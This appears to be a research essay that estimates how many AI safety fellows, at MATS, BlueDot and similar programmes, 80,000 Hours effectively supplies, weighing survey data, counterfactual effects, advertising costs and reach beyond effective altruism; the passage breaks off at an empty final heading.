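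In May 2026, MATS (2026) compiled 31 analyses of how it selects fellows, using application data from five cohorts. Its summary covers many topics, including coding tests, references and publications, but gives no figure for how applicants heard of the programme.

Even a current figure would be hard to interpret, because many applicants have applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of summer 2026 applicants were returning. They did much better than newcomers, and made up 86 of the 188 applicants whom at least one mentor's group ranked. An applicant who heard of MATS from 80,000 Hours in 2024, was turned down, and got in two years later might name 80,000 Hours as her source or just say that she had applied before.

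MATS also asked applicants which AI safety courses, programmes and organisations they had been involved with. This is useful because people can remember taking a course more reliably than they can judge what influenced them. In 2026, however, the form swapped two sets of follow-up questions, so applicants who ticked "research program" were asked about courses, and those who ticked "structured course" were asked about research programmes. As MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains, the details are unreliable for anyone who didn't tick both.

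MATS could still count how many kinds of involvement each person had ticked, but the count was almost useless for predicting who would make a mentor's list. Given one applicant who made a list and one who didn't, using the count to tell them apart would work about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

MATS also asked applicants to rank several AI risks, and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ranking. This score better predicted who made a mentor's list than the question about courses and programmes did. Only 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth made one, compared with 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth. A careful reader of 80,000 Hours' articles might score well while having few courses or programmes to tick, so even a complete list of these could miss much of what prepared them. The score may also favour people who have read the same things as MATS's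 staff, which would help 80,000 Hours' readers too.

### BlueDot's 15%

BlueDot asks every applicant where they heard about the course. Jones (2024) sorted the answers into rough categories in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*.

| Where accepted participants had heard of the course | Share |
|---|---|
| The EA community in general | 20% |
| Other recommendations | 20% |
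| 80,000 Hours (website and advising) | 15% |
| Search engines | 8% |
| MATS, GovAI and three other named sources combined | 5% |
| Everything else | 32% |

80,000 Hours contributed more of the people BlueDot accepted than any other single organisation Jones names. Its share of all applicants must have been smaller, because BlueDot accepted 58% of the applicants who came from 80,000 Hours, which Jones describes as a high proportion. Jones doesn't give the overall acceptance rate, but if it was 40%, about 10% of applicants came from 80,000 Hours, and if it was 30%, about 8% did.

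BlueDot accepted only 15% of the applicants who came from Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, and 14% of those who came from BlueDot's own LinkedIn adverts. It doesn't normally consider where applicants come from, and decides mostly on their answers to three open questions. Jones suggests that people from 80,000 Hours and LessWrong were more likely to share BlueDot's view of AI safety and to have thought about how they could help. Anyone who has worked through 80,000 Hours' career advice has had practice explaining how they could help.

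Applicants from 80,000 Hours stood out much less once they were on the course. About 16% of these participants submitted a project that BlueDot rated as high-quality, compared with 30% of those from LessWrong and about 15% of all participants. Projects are an imperfect measure, because some of the most senior participants were too busy to do one or were already doing similar work in their jobs. But the high acceptance rate is also only weak evidence that 80,000 Hours sends better participants, because BlueDot's "strong yes" applicants in general were barely more likely than the others to produce a good project.

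The categories also hide some of 80,000 Hours' influence. If an adviser recommends the course to someone who then recommends it to a colleague, the colleague is counted under "other recommendations" or "the EA community". People may also hear of the course in one place and decide to apply because of something they read elsewhere. One participant read the curriculum, most of BlueDot's website and a favourable Reddit thread before applying. Another said that seeing the course materials prompted them to apply.

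BlueDot's review of its next course, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024), does not break down applicants by source. It does give the cost of paid advertising, which was about £76 per application on LinkedIn and £1,575 on Reddit.

Each accepted participant from LinkedIn cost about £228, so replacing 15 people from 80,000 Hours with LinkedIn recruits would have cost roughly £3,400. That may understate the referrals' value, because none of the participants from LinkedIn adverts in the March course produced a high-quality project.

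If 80,000 Hours had the same share at MATS, it would account for about 18 of the roughly 120 offers in the summer 2026 cohort. This is only a rough indication of scale, because MATS applicants are usually further along, and many who found BlueDot through 80,000 Hours would name BlueDot when they applied to MATS. But MATS advertises directly on 80,000 Hours' job board.

### What people in the field say brought them in

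The most detailed survey is from 2020, when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked 217 people what had led them to their work (Rose 2021, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*). Open Philanthropy invited people whom it or its advisers expected to have especially valuable careers. Most of them did longtermist work or were interested in it, which includes AI safety among other areas.

Respondents first described in their own words what had most increased the good they expected to do, and chose up to four factors. They then rated 34 listed organisations, pieces of writing and discussion groups, and named the three that had helped them most. In one of the scoring systems Rose used, "slightly helped" was worth one point, "helped" three and "helped me a lot" ten. The data scientist who applied to MATS might give 80,000 Hours ten points and LessWrong one, even if she had named only LessWrong on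 her application.

80,000 Hours mattered to many respondents. It was in the top group of influences, which did well on every measure Rose used. That group also included local and university EA groups, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. No influence on the list received more than 10% of the points. When respondents could name anything, about 62% of their answers were things like a supportive family or "the EA community" rather than a particular person, organisation or piece of writing.

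The rankings depended heavily on whether respondents were shown a list. Local EA groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when people answered without a list, but fourth or seventh when they had one. Open Philanthropy moved up from 13th or 15th without the list to first or second with it. Rose recommends mostly ignoring its position because it was running the survey, knew who had given each answer and funded other organisations on the list. Rose also checked 50 respondents in detail. About a fifth had named an organisation, piece of writing or discussion group as a top factor, then ranked a different one above it when they saw the list.

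Rose had to assign some of the credit by hand. When someone named 80,000 Hours' advising, Rose gave half the credit to 80,000 Hours and half to the adviser. This would lower 80,000 Hours' share of the data scientist's four contacts from a half to three-eighths. The split makes some sense for judging which individuals matter, but it understates the organisation's contribution, because 80,000 Hours employed the adviser.

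Open Philanthropy also asked how people first came across EA or related ideas. Rose couldn't settle on a single source in about 15% of cases. Another person was involved in 36% of respondents' accounts. Of those who started with 80,000 Hours' website, four found it by searching for something about careers that do good, two heard about it from a friend, and many didn't say or couldn't remember.

The survey provides little evidence about today's fellowships. Rose thinks most of the influences it recorded date from 2015 to 2018, before MATS or BlueDot existed. It also covers mostly people who succeeded, so it misses those who read 80,000 Hours, tried to enter the field and gave up. There doesn't seem to be a newer public survey like it.

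80,000 Hours has surveyed its own users, but it recruited some respondents through personal messages to people its programmes had helped. Many respondents also did not answer the question about how they had first heard of the organisation, possibly because of a fault in the form.

Fellowship organisers also claim credit for people entering the field. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and calls itself the "primary mediator" for a very large fraction of them. Some of the 80 probably also read 80,000 Hours or took a BlueDot course.

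Such claims are hard to check from outside. Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their claims about results. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never made the investigations public. Kidd also asked what further data from MATS would be useful. Figures on the sources that applicants name would be useful, with separate figures for those who got in and those who didn't.

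## Whether those applicants would have come anyway

Some of the people who name 80,000 Hours on an application form would have applied without it. The difference a referral made (its counterfactual effect) is hard to measure because it can't be observed directly. 80,000 Hours and the fellowships have mostly asked people to guess what would have happened without the referral.

### Conversion, acceleration and replacement

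A referral converts someone if they would otherwise have done different work. Carina Prunkl is a fairly clear case. According to 80,000 Hours' notes to its 2018 annual review, she finished a doctorate in the philosophy of quantum mechanics and planned an academic career in the philosophy of physics. She then read 80,000 Hours' research, learned about AI governance and applied for advising, which pointed her to a research scholars programme at the Future of Humanity Institute. She got in and went on to work on the ethics and governance of AI.

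Acceleration means that someone who would have joined a fellowship anyway joins sooner. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, so a person who would have missed the deadline without seeing it on the job board might start about four months earlier.

Replacement means one fellow takes a place another would have had. The field gains only if the new fellow does better work, and the gain is the difference between their work.

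Even when 80,000 Hours brings in someone who wouldn't have come anyway, the number of fellows may not grow. Suppose a banker reads one of its problem profiles, retrains and takes the last place at MATS, and the physicist who would have had that place goes back to her university job. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters similarly argues that a job placement adds to the field only if the person wouldn't otherwise have got there and the employer couldn't have found someone equally good.

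### How 80,000 Hours has measured its effect

80,000 Hours began by counting plan changes. Under its original definition, someone had to become at least 20 percentage points more or less confident in a career path, cause or next step, such as a student going from 30% to 50% sure of doing AI research. The person also had to credit 80,000 Hours with the shift, and there had to be a plausible story about how 80,000 Hours had caused it.

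An early evaluation, 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014), covered 107 people, 39 of whom were earning to give. Those 39 expected to donate more than £2.5 million over three years and attributed £700,000 of it to 80,000 Hours, so they were evidently willing to say they would have given much of the money anyway.

80,000 Hours used to count a 20-point change in someone's confidence in a career plan as a significant plan change. Few people can say whether their confidence has moved that much, and going from 80% to 100% sure of an existing plan would technically have counted too. *New definition of a significant plan change* replaced this rule in 2015. People now had to say that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase the good they did over their lifetime. Staff would count these reports every month,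 estimate the average value of a change every year or two, and multiply the count by that average to get the total effect.

An internship in a new area didn't count as a plan change if the person then returned to their original field. By that rule, someone who did a fellowship such as MATS and went back to their old career wouldn't have counted, although today they would count as a placement.

In October 2015, 80,000 Hours started scoring each plan change 0.1, 1 or 10, according to how much difference staff thought it had made. 80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes* (2016) reports 1,854 changes worth 1,504.8 points, an average of about 0.8. Of the 32 changes scored 10 in 2015 and 2016, half were moves to effective altruism organisations and only two were into AI safety research.

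Staff later introduced scores of 100 and 1,000. Someone who became an AI strategy researcher at a leading organisation, in significant part because of 80,000 Hours, might score 100. Someone starting graduate school with AI safety in mind might score 10, because they had roughly a 10% chance of a result worth 100. The total was the sum of the scores for all changes.

The points looked more exact than they were. 80,000 Hours originally meant a score of 100 to stand for very roughly $1 million to $10 million of value. The points also made a poor target. In 2017, 80,000 Hours set out to triple them while concentrating on changes scored 10, which take one to three years to produce, and had to drop the target halfway through the year. Still, 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reports 50 new changes scored 10, up from 19 in 2016.

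Knowing exactly what would have happened otherwise still wouldn't settle who deserves the credit, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged in a footnote to its 2018 notes. Suppose a career change worth 50 units required both an 80,000 Hours article and a BlueDot course. Each organisation can claim all 50 units, because the change wouldn't have happened without it, so together they claim 100. If either one alone would have been enough, neither made a difference and each can claim nothing. 80,000 Hours said it had not found a better way to allocate credit.

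The answer also depends on whether "without 80,000 Hours" means that the organisation never existed or that it stopped work now. 80,000 Hours (2016) estimated that if its staff stopped work the next day, the website and community would still cause about 50 plan changes a month for some time. If an old article persuaded a reader to change plans, 80,000 Hours' existence contributed to that change, but this year's budget may not have.

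### Why it gave up the points

Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, followed up with some of the people who had made the best plan changes in the 2018 review. When she asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, some gave the organization a much smaller role than it had claimed. She estimated that the review had overstated the effect of the tracked changes by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours then re-examined its earlier cases, and five that had scored 100 or more no longer met its standard.

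80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* says the most important mistake the organisation found in 2019 was being too optimistic about how easy it is to change the long-term direction of someone's career. This applied particularly to people with ties to effective altruism, whom the community might well have helped anyway. Many likely MATS applicants fit that description.

80,000 Hours had also overvalued acceleration, because it ignored the skills and experience people would have gained in the meantime. Someone who leaves a software job a year early gets an extra year in AI safety, but arrives with one less year of engineering experience.

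In 2019, 80,000 Hours designed two systems to replace its points system. Staff investigated a few especially valuable cases in depth as "top plan changes", asking about other influences and what would have happened otherwise. They applied a simpler test to many more people to identify "criteria-based plan changes". Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, reported 188 criteria-based changes and 12 new top plan changes for 2020, and the removal of an old top plan change that no longer qualified.

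By the 2022 user survey, a criteria-based change meant that someone had taken a different job or graduate course, with at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. Of the 1,021 respondents who said 80,000 Hours had increased the good they did, 266 met these criteria. The 30% threshold is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't establish that all 266 changes depended on 80,000 Hours. If the chance were exactly 30% for each person, we would expect about 80 of the changes to have depended on it.

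80,000 Hours now mostly publishes job board placements, which it counts equally whether or not the person would have found the opening elsewhere, such as on LinkedIn. For its strongest cases, the headhunting team requires that the employer wasn't already considering the person.

Placements are quicker to count than plan changes, and employers can confirm them. But 80,000 Hours has largely stopped publishing estimates of what would have happened without its help. It still analyses its effects internally, and it cut its paid advertising after one such analysis.

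### What MATS scholars would have done

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars, as it then called its fellows, to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…". Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, give the four main answers:

| Most likely alternative | Share of scholars |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
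| A job at a technology company, not on alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

According to the summary, scholars could give several answers, but the instructions were to pick the one that fitted best. If each scholar picked only one, 37% would have been doing alignment research that winter anyway, and MATS mainly gave them better conditions for it. One scholar would have joined the Astra fellowship instead, or continued their PhD research if Astra hadn't existed either.

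The 21% at technology companies seem the most likely to have been drawn into AI safety by 80,000 Hours. But the question covered only one winter, and someone writing ordinary software in January could have moved into safety research by the summer.

The question was also about what scholars would have done without MATS, not without 80,000 Hours. A scholar who would have stayed at a technology company without MATS might still have heard of MATS from a friend if 80,000 Hours had never existed. The survey is therefore better evidence of what people do without a place at MATS than of what they do without a referral from 80,000 Hours.

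### Kidd's case for acceleration

Kidd has explained that MATS puts acceleration ahead of conversion because producing a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out along the way, and much of the necessary knowledge passes from a few mentors to their apprentices. Meanwhile, many applicants MATS rejects are already proficient researchers or engineers who can't find anything better. Kidd expects that without programmes like MATS, junior researchers would get a grant and move to a research hub, "hoping that a mentor responds to their emails".

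Short AGI timelines strengthen this argument. If AGI arrives in early 2034, someone who starts in 2027 rather than 2028 can work for seven years beforehand instead of six. According to *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*, donors and researchers typically thought getting someone into a senior position one to three years sooner was worth more than $1 million in extra donations. 80,000 Hours later noticed that it had been overvaluing this kind of acceleration, so the true figure may be much lower.

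The evidence that MATS speeds people up is weaker than the argument that it does. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. Another question was about whether they would have published at all, rather than how soon, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. That figure doesn't separate "probably" from the weaker "possibly".

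Kidd's case also applies less well to 80,000 Hours than to MATS. MATS can speed up a capable person by giving them a mentor, an office and money for three months. When 80,000 Hours tells the same person about MATS, they only hear of it sooner than they otherwise would have, and probably not much sooner if they already read LessWrong. 80,000 Hours can do more for people like Prunkl, who weren't looking for the field.

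### Comparing people just above and below the line

Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes she examined had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part. She proposes comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out, by checking how many in each group work full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Programmes already have the application scores and could find most of the outcomes on LinkedIn, but they would need past applicants' consent or another lawful basis for using the data.

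The method works only if luck largely decides who falls on each side of the line. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating barely changed, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, easily enough to reorder people with similar scores.

Small samples are a problem. If 75% of 126 people with offers ended up in the field, against 60% of 63 on the waitlist, the gap would only just be distinguishable from chance. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling data from several programmes.

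Another commenter, who has worked with the bootcamp organiser ML4Good, made the more basic objection that a comparison of borderline applicants leaves out the strongest ones. In their experience, the best three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters, answering a similar question from someone else, argued that the best applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without the programme. Both could be right, so a borderline comparison would help MATS decide whether to add ten places but might not show how much good MATS does in total.

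A participant in the same discussion suggested going further and choosing at random among the best applicants for one round. Kidd resisted, because mentors volunteer their time, choose their own fellows and want to work only with the strongest. That is a fair reason not to randomise, but it doesn't apply to studying past applicants.

80,000 Hours could use the borderline method too, since it turns away most people who apply for advising. It could also pick newsletter subscribers at random, email half of them about a MATS round, and ask MATS how many in each half applied. This test would measure only the effect of telling people about the round, but would cost very little.

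### An example with 126 places

MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026, made 126 offers and put 63 people on a waitlist, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of a set of web pages about MATS's selection process that name no author. The offers amount to 5.7% of applications, which is consistent with the rate of about 4–7% that MATS gives applicants on its own website, though anything from 88 to 154 offers would also fit.

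Suppose that 15% of the people at every stage came through 80,000 Hours. The figure is taken from 80,000 Hours' share of the people BlueDot accepted onto one course in 2024. MATS has not published its own figure for 2026.

| Stage | Everyone | Through 80,000 Hours (assumed) | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 330 | 1,873 |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 121 | 683 |
| Got an offer | 126 | 19 | 107 |
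| Waitlisted | 63 | 9 | 54 |

If 80,000 Hours hadn't existed and none of the 330 had applied, MATS would still have made 126 offers, and the main difference would have been who got them. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the size of the cohort limits the number of offers. MATS would have had 19 of those offers left to make, and could have chosen from the 54 people on the waitlist, each of whom had been ranked by at least one mentor's group.

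The gain from the referrals is then

19 × (1 − *a*) × *d*

where *a* is the share of the 19 who would have applied anyway, and *d* is how much more each of the others contributes than their replacement, as a fraction of what an average fellow contributes. If half would have applied anyway and the rest are 10% better than their replacements, the gain is 0.95, or about one extra fellow's work. If they are 50% better, it is nearly five. If the replacements are just as good, it is zero. These values of *a* and *d* are made up, but they show how far a claim of 19 fellows could be from the real effect.

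The fellowship itself helps people's careers, so comparing the later careers of fellows and waitlisted people would be the wrong way to estimate *d*. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 21 with getting them a mentor's reference. A replacement would have had these benefits too.

Places also aren't fully interchangeable. Mentors ranked 25 applicants interested in technical governance, and MATS made offers to 20 of them, leaving only five on the waitlist. If 80,000 Hours had supplied ten of the 20, MATS might have struggled to replace them, and some mentors might have had no one they wanted.

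More good applicants could also lead to more places. MATS had 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 and made twice as many offers in 2026, so its size isn't fixed. ML4Good, a smaller programme, sometimes admits everyone above a set standard, and then each additional strong applicant can add a participant straight away.

The connection is less direct at MATS. Rocket and colleagues said that mentor time and funding limited the number of scholars, and funding depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors. Cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour made room for about 18 more people that winter, close to the 19 in the example. Strong applicants may help MATS keep its mentors, but nobody has shown that a larger pool brought more money or more places.

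80,000 Hours may increase the number of places more when someone it helped becomes a mentor. Neel Nanda mentored ten of the 63 MATS scholars in winter 2023–24. But MATS was short of money and mentors wanted more scholars than it could admit, so without Nanda it would probably have given most of those ten places to other mentors.

### The cost to people MATS turns down

On the same assumption, about 311 of the 330 applicants from 80,000 Hours got no offer. If the number of places is fixed, the referrals may have added no fellows, but these applicants still spent time applying.

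The time spent applying varies a lot. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* reports 31 hours, but suggests that most people spent less. If people who left before the final stage in 2026 spent two hours each and those who reached it spent 20, the 311 applicants spent about 2,500 hours in total, or roughly 130 for each of the 19 offers. A 12-week fellowship at 40 hours a week takes 480 hours, so the time spent applying is substantial but not absurd, provided that the referrals make a real difference to who becomes a fellow.

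Some of that time is useful practice. Rocket and colleagues say that applicants and scholars often found the selection problems fun and a good way to build skills. Returning applicants made up about 26% of the 2026 total, and mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. A referral that ends in rejection can therefore lead to a place a year later.

But MATS suggests that people who haven't improved may not reapply, so the higher rate doesn't mean any given person should expect to do better the second time. And 481 of the 567 returning applicants didn't make any mentor's list.

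The field can also lose people it would like to keep when fellowships reject them. Rocket and colleagues describe those who narrowly missed a place as "generally quite talented". Kidd points out that someone rejected by Google can go to another large technology company, whereas AI safety has only about 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers and few alternatives for people who are turned down. For many, he thinks the best option is a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job, which can be deeply unsatisfying for someone who expects AGI soon. Readers whom 80,000 Hours has just persuaded that AGI may be close are likely to feel this dissatisfaction more than most.

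Kidd likes the idea of giving rejected applicants tailored advice but says it would be expensive. He also likes publishing application statistics, which would cost much less. 80,000 Hours could put MATS's 5.7% acceptance rate next to its link to the program, so readers know the odds before they start the form.

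## How far it reaches people outside effective altruism

80,000 Hours probably makes the most difference to people whom nobody else in the field would have reached. People with no link to EA are more likely to be in this group than regular users of the EA Forum. The number of people from outside EA that it sends to fellowships depends partly on how "outside" is defined.

### Three meanings of "outside"

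A person can be outside EA at three different points:

- Before: they had no contact with EA until they found 80,000 Hours.
- When applying: they don't think of themselves as part of EA when they apply to a fellowship.
- Afterwards: they have no tie to an EA organisation once the fellowship is over.

Suppose a programmer in Manchester watches the AI in Context film about *AI 2027* because YouTube recommends it. She follows the link to 80,000 Hours, takes BlueDot's technical course and eventually gets into MATS, without ever coming across the term "effective altruism". She was outside EA before she watched the film and when she applied. Whether she is outside it afterwards depends on her next job and on what counts as a tie to EA. Coefficient Giving has funded 80,000 Hours, BlueDot and MATS, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a member of its staff. If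 taking part in something the foundation funds counts as a tie, watching the film already gave her one, and hardly anybody in AI safety would be outside EA. It is more useful to count people as inside EA only if they work for an organisation that runs or funds the EA community, or regularly take part in that community.

Real careers are more mixed:

| | Before 80,000 Hours | When applying | Afterwards |
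|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer (made up) | Outside | Outside | Depends on her next job |
| Catherine Brewer | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Neel Nanda | Inside | Inside (he applied for internships) | Outside, judging by his employer |

Brewer found 80,000 Hours before university while searching online for careers, then helped to run the EA group at Oxford. Friends there argued with Brewer about AI safety, and someone from the group suggested the summer fellowship now called ERA. Brewer then did a second fellowship, at GovAI, before getting a job at Coefficient Giving. Nanda had come across EA through LessWrong after reading a Harry Potter fan fiction at 14. He says he already knew some of the people his 80,000 Hours adviser connected him to, but hadn't got round to contacting them.

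Jared Wilhelm, whom 80,000 Hours quotes in *We've Been Blown Away by the Support for Our Book Launch*, may be the closest real case to the programmer. He was leaving the US government after more than two decades when a fighter pilot in his Pentagon cubicle asked if he had heard of 80,000 Hours. He hadn't, but he went on to read its career reviews and its book and talk to its advisers, and he is now an AI and national security fellow. He doesn't mention whether he had heard of effective altruism, or what he thinks of it now.

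Whether 80,000 Hours brings new people into the field depends mostly on whether the people it reaches had already encountered effective altruism. For the concern that AI safety recruits from one small social circle, it matters more whether newcomers then join that circle.

### What surveys of EAs leave out

80,000 Hours is one of the main ways into effective altruism (EA). In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said it was important for getting involved, and 16% said they first heard of EA there. The 16% is up from 3–5% in 2014 and 2015, and the share was about a quarter among the most recent joiners. In the same survey, 34% named 80,000 Hours among the largest influences on how much good they could do.

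80,000 Hours deliberately draws in people from outside effective altruism and brings some of them into the community, as it did with Brewer. In the 2023 *FAQ on the relationship between 80,000 Hours and the effective altruism community*, one of its leaders says its mission is not to build EA, but that introducing people to the community "might be among the main ways we've had an impact". The programmer would probably hear about EA from someone between watching the film and reaching MATS.

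Although 59% of respondents found 80,000 Hours important, only 16% first heard of EA from it. At least 43% of respondents, or nearly three-quarters of those who found it important, must therefore have first heard of EA somewhere else. The figures also depend on who took the survey, because 18.5% of respondents came to it through 80,000 Hours. Without them, the 59% falls to 53% and the 16% to 11.5%.

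The survey can't show how many 80,000 Hours users stay outside EA, because those people don't fill in a survey of EAs. It gives the share of EAs who used 80,000 Hours, but calculating the share of users who became EAs also requires the total number of users. The 2023 FAQ put the website's target group at about 100,000 people, around ten times the size of the EA community, which implies roughly 10,000 EAs. If 59% of them got involved partly through 80,000 Hours, that is about 5,900 people.

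| Who counts as a user | Users | Share who are in EA | Share who stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only very committed users (made up) | 10,000 | 59% | 41% |
| The website's whole target group | 100,000 | 6% | 94% |
| Newsletter subscribers at the end of 2024 | 562,535 | 1% | 99% |

All three rows fit the same survey result. The first is only an illustration, and the last probably includes many people who never open the newsletter, so the true figure for potential fellowship applicants could be almost anywhere between them.

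### What its own users said

In a 2022 survey of 80,000 Hours users, 61% of respondents had already heard of EA when they came across 80,000 Hours, so as many as 39% had not. 80,000 Hours publicised the survey in its newsletter and podcast, on the EA Forum and in EA Facebook groups, and emailed everyone it had advised. People with EA ties were therefore more likely to see the survey than occasional users of the job board.

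Only 4% of respondents reported no engagement with EA, and 24% reported mild engagement. These figures may overstate the audience's commitment to EA, because the form's examples of engagement included using 80,000 Hours' own services. It listed spending about five hours on the 80,000 Hours website as mild engagement, subscribing to its podcast as moderate, and applying for career coaching as considerable. A podcast subscriber who had never been to an EA event could easily have chosen "moderate".

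Few US adults know about EA or 80,000 Hours. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) reports a survey of about 5,600 of them. About 12% claimed to have heard of EA, but 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a made-up term. Based on how respondents explained EA, the paper estimates that only 1–2% of adults knew what it was. About 1% had heard of 80,000 Hours. An American who comes across 80,000 Hours by chance will therefore almost always be new to EA, yet most of the users who answered in 2022 were not. Probably its users came largely from the small group of people who already knew about EA, and users from that group were also more likely to answer.

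Jamie E and Moss also give a reason to be careful about asking applicants whether they are effective altruists. When people who didn't know of EA read a short description of it, 57% liked the idea and 7% disliked it. Among those who already knew of it, 20% to 28% felt negative about it. Those who had also heard of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder promoted EA, liked EA less than those who hadn't. An applicant could share most of EA's ideas and have several friends in it, but look like an outsider on a form because they don't want to be called an effective altruist.

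In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Unprompted, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 25% named a university group. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* warns that some respondents came through organisations that do this kind of recruitment, and that most of the effects date from 2020 to 2022. The same post suggests that EA was a much more common route into useful AI safety work before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. This is one grantmaker's impression, but it is probably right, given how much AI has been in the news since then. If so, older surveys will overstate how many of today's fellowship applicants have an EA background.

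### $4.8 million of advertising

80,000 Hours' most expensive attempt to reach new people was paid advertising, with $4.8 million spent on social media ads and sponsorship of YouTube creators between the start of 2023 and mid-2025. Sponsorship had already brought in some outsiders. In the 2022 user survey, people who chose "other" for how they first heard of EA often mentioned an 80,000 Hours sponsorship, for instance with the YouTubers Ali Abdaal and Tom Scott.

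The newsletter grew from about 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later. The $4.8 million in spending works out to about $17 per new subscriber. This is a rough estimate because the spending figure covers six more months than the subscriber figures, and some people would have signed up without seeing an ad.

BlueDot's LinkedIn ads filled places on its course for £228 (roughly $290) each. To match that cost, 80,000 Hours would have needed about one in 17 of its new subscribers to get a place. That seems very unlikely for a newsletter, although 80,000 Hours' ads were also meant to help people into many other kinds of work.

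80,000 Hours analysed the ads in the second quarter of 2025 and concluded that they were not attracting "particularly promising users" as cheaply as it wanted. It says results had, on average, met or exceeded its expectations until then. The most likely explanation is that the ads produced plenty of sign-ups but too few of the people 80,000 Hours most wanted.

80,000 Hours hasn't published the analysis or explained how it decides who is promising, which makes the result hard to apply to outsiders. If it gave credit for altruism as well as ability, a first-rate security engineer motivated simply by fear of AI would have scored lower than an equally good one who reads the EA Forum. The analysis could then have underestimated how well the ads find people for fellowships.

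80,000 Hours cut its marketing budget from about $3 million in 2024 to about $1 million a year, and moved towards unpaid methods, especially video. It kept its book giveaway, which sent out about 32,000 books in 2024. Newsletter growth slowed in the second half of 2025 and website visits fell, which 80,000 Hours attributes mainly to the cut. It continued some paid marketing, and by the end of 2025 it had a formal sub-team for marketing and design and had hired an outreach coordinator.

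### "AI-first" audiences and Chinese students

Since deciding to concentrate on AI, 80,000 Hours has also experimented with what it calls "AI-first" audiences. It doesn't define the term, which presumably means people who come because they are interested in AI and may never have looked for advice on doing good. The AI in Context films, which have millions of views, seem well suited to them.

A second plan was to reach more Chinese students in English-speaking countries. 80,000 Hours may be able to reach people whom EA's other routes miss. In the 2024 EA Survey, 22% of non-White respondents had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours, compared with 13% of White respondents. But Chinese students would have fewer programmes to choose from. A Chinese student in Boston could apply to MATS, but an American policy fellowship would be much less useful to her because most federal jobs require US citizenship.

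80,000 Hours has published no results for either audience.

### The Penguin book

The marketing team spent the start of 2026 preparing to launch *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, which Penguin Random House published in the US on 26 May and in the UK two days later. The book is a new edition of the career guide, which Ben Todd spent most of a year revising.

In *80,000 Hours is coming to bookstores in May*, Bella and 80000_Hours (2026) call the book a "cause-agnostic introduction" to finding a satisfying and useful job. It has new chapters on the risks of AI and on which skills will stay valuable, but most of it is about choosing a career. They admit that a new book on careers in the age of AI might have been more popular, but say it would have taken about four times as long to make.

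The general book may be the better choice for reaching outsiders. A graduate bored at a consulting firm might buy a book about finding a better job and only then discover that its authors are worried about AI. The book could also win back some of the people critics expected 80,000 Hours to lose when it narrowed its focus.

According to Bella and 80000_Hours, surveys suggest that more than 95% of college graduates have never heard of 80,000 Hours. The self-published 2017 edition of its book reached about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hopes to reach about 200,000 within two years. Penguin bills the British edition as an "instant Sunday Times bestseller". The Denver bookshop Tattered Cover lists the American edition as a national bestseller and quotes *The Economist* calling it "original and helpful". Sales figures don't seem to be public, so it isn't clear whether the book is on course to reach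 200,000 readers.

A place on a bestseller list is also weak evidence of new readers. Most lists count advance orders as first-week sales, and 80,000 Hours asked readers of the EA Forum to order early, for themselves or for a friend. Much of the praise 80,000 Hours collected came from people it had already persuaded. The writer Andy Masley called the original "one of the great holy texts", and Max Farrens, who credits 80,000 Hours with his job at the Dwarkesh Podcast, sent the new edition to his little brother.

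The book's publicity tour probably did more to reach people outside effective altruism. In *This feels like my life's work, and it's out today*, Todd mentions an interview with Vox, an upcoming one on the economics podcast EconTalk, and a question-and-answer session on one of Reddit's general forums. Few people in those audiences will apply to MATS this year, since a reader would first have to take a course and probably do some research. Any effect the book has on fellowships may take years to show, and by then many readers will have forgotten that they started with it.

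### Whether newcomers' motives matter

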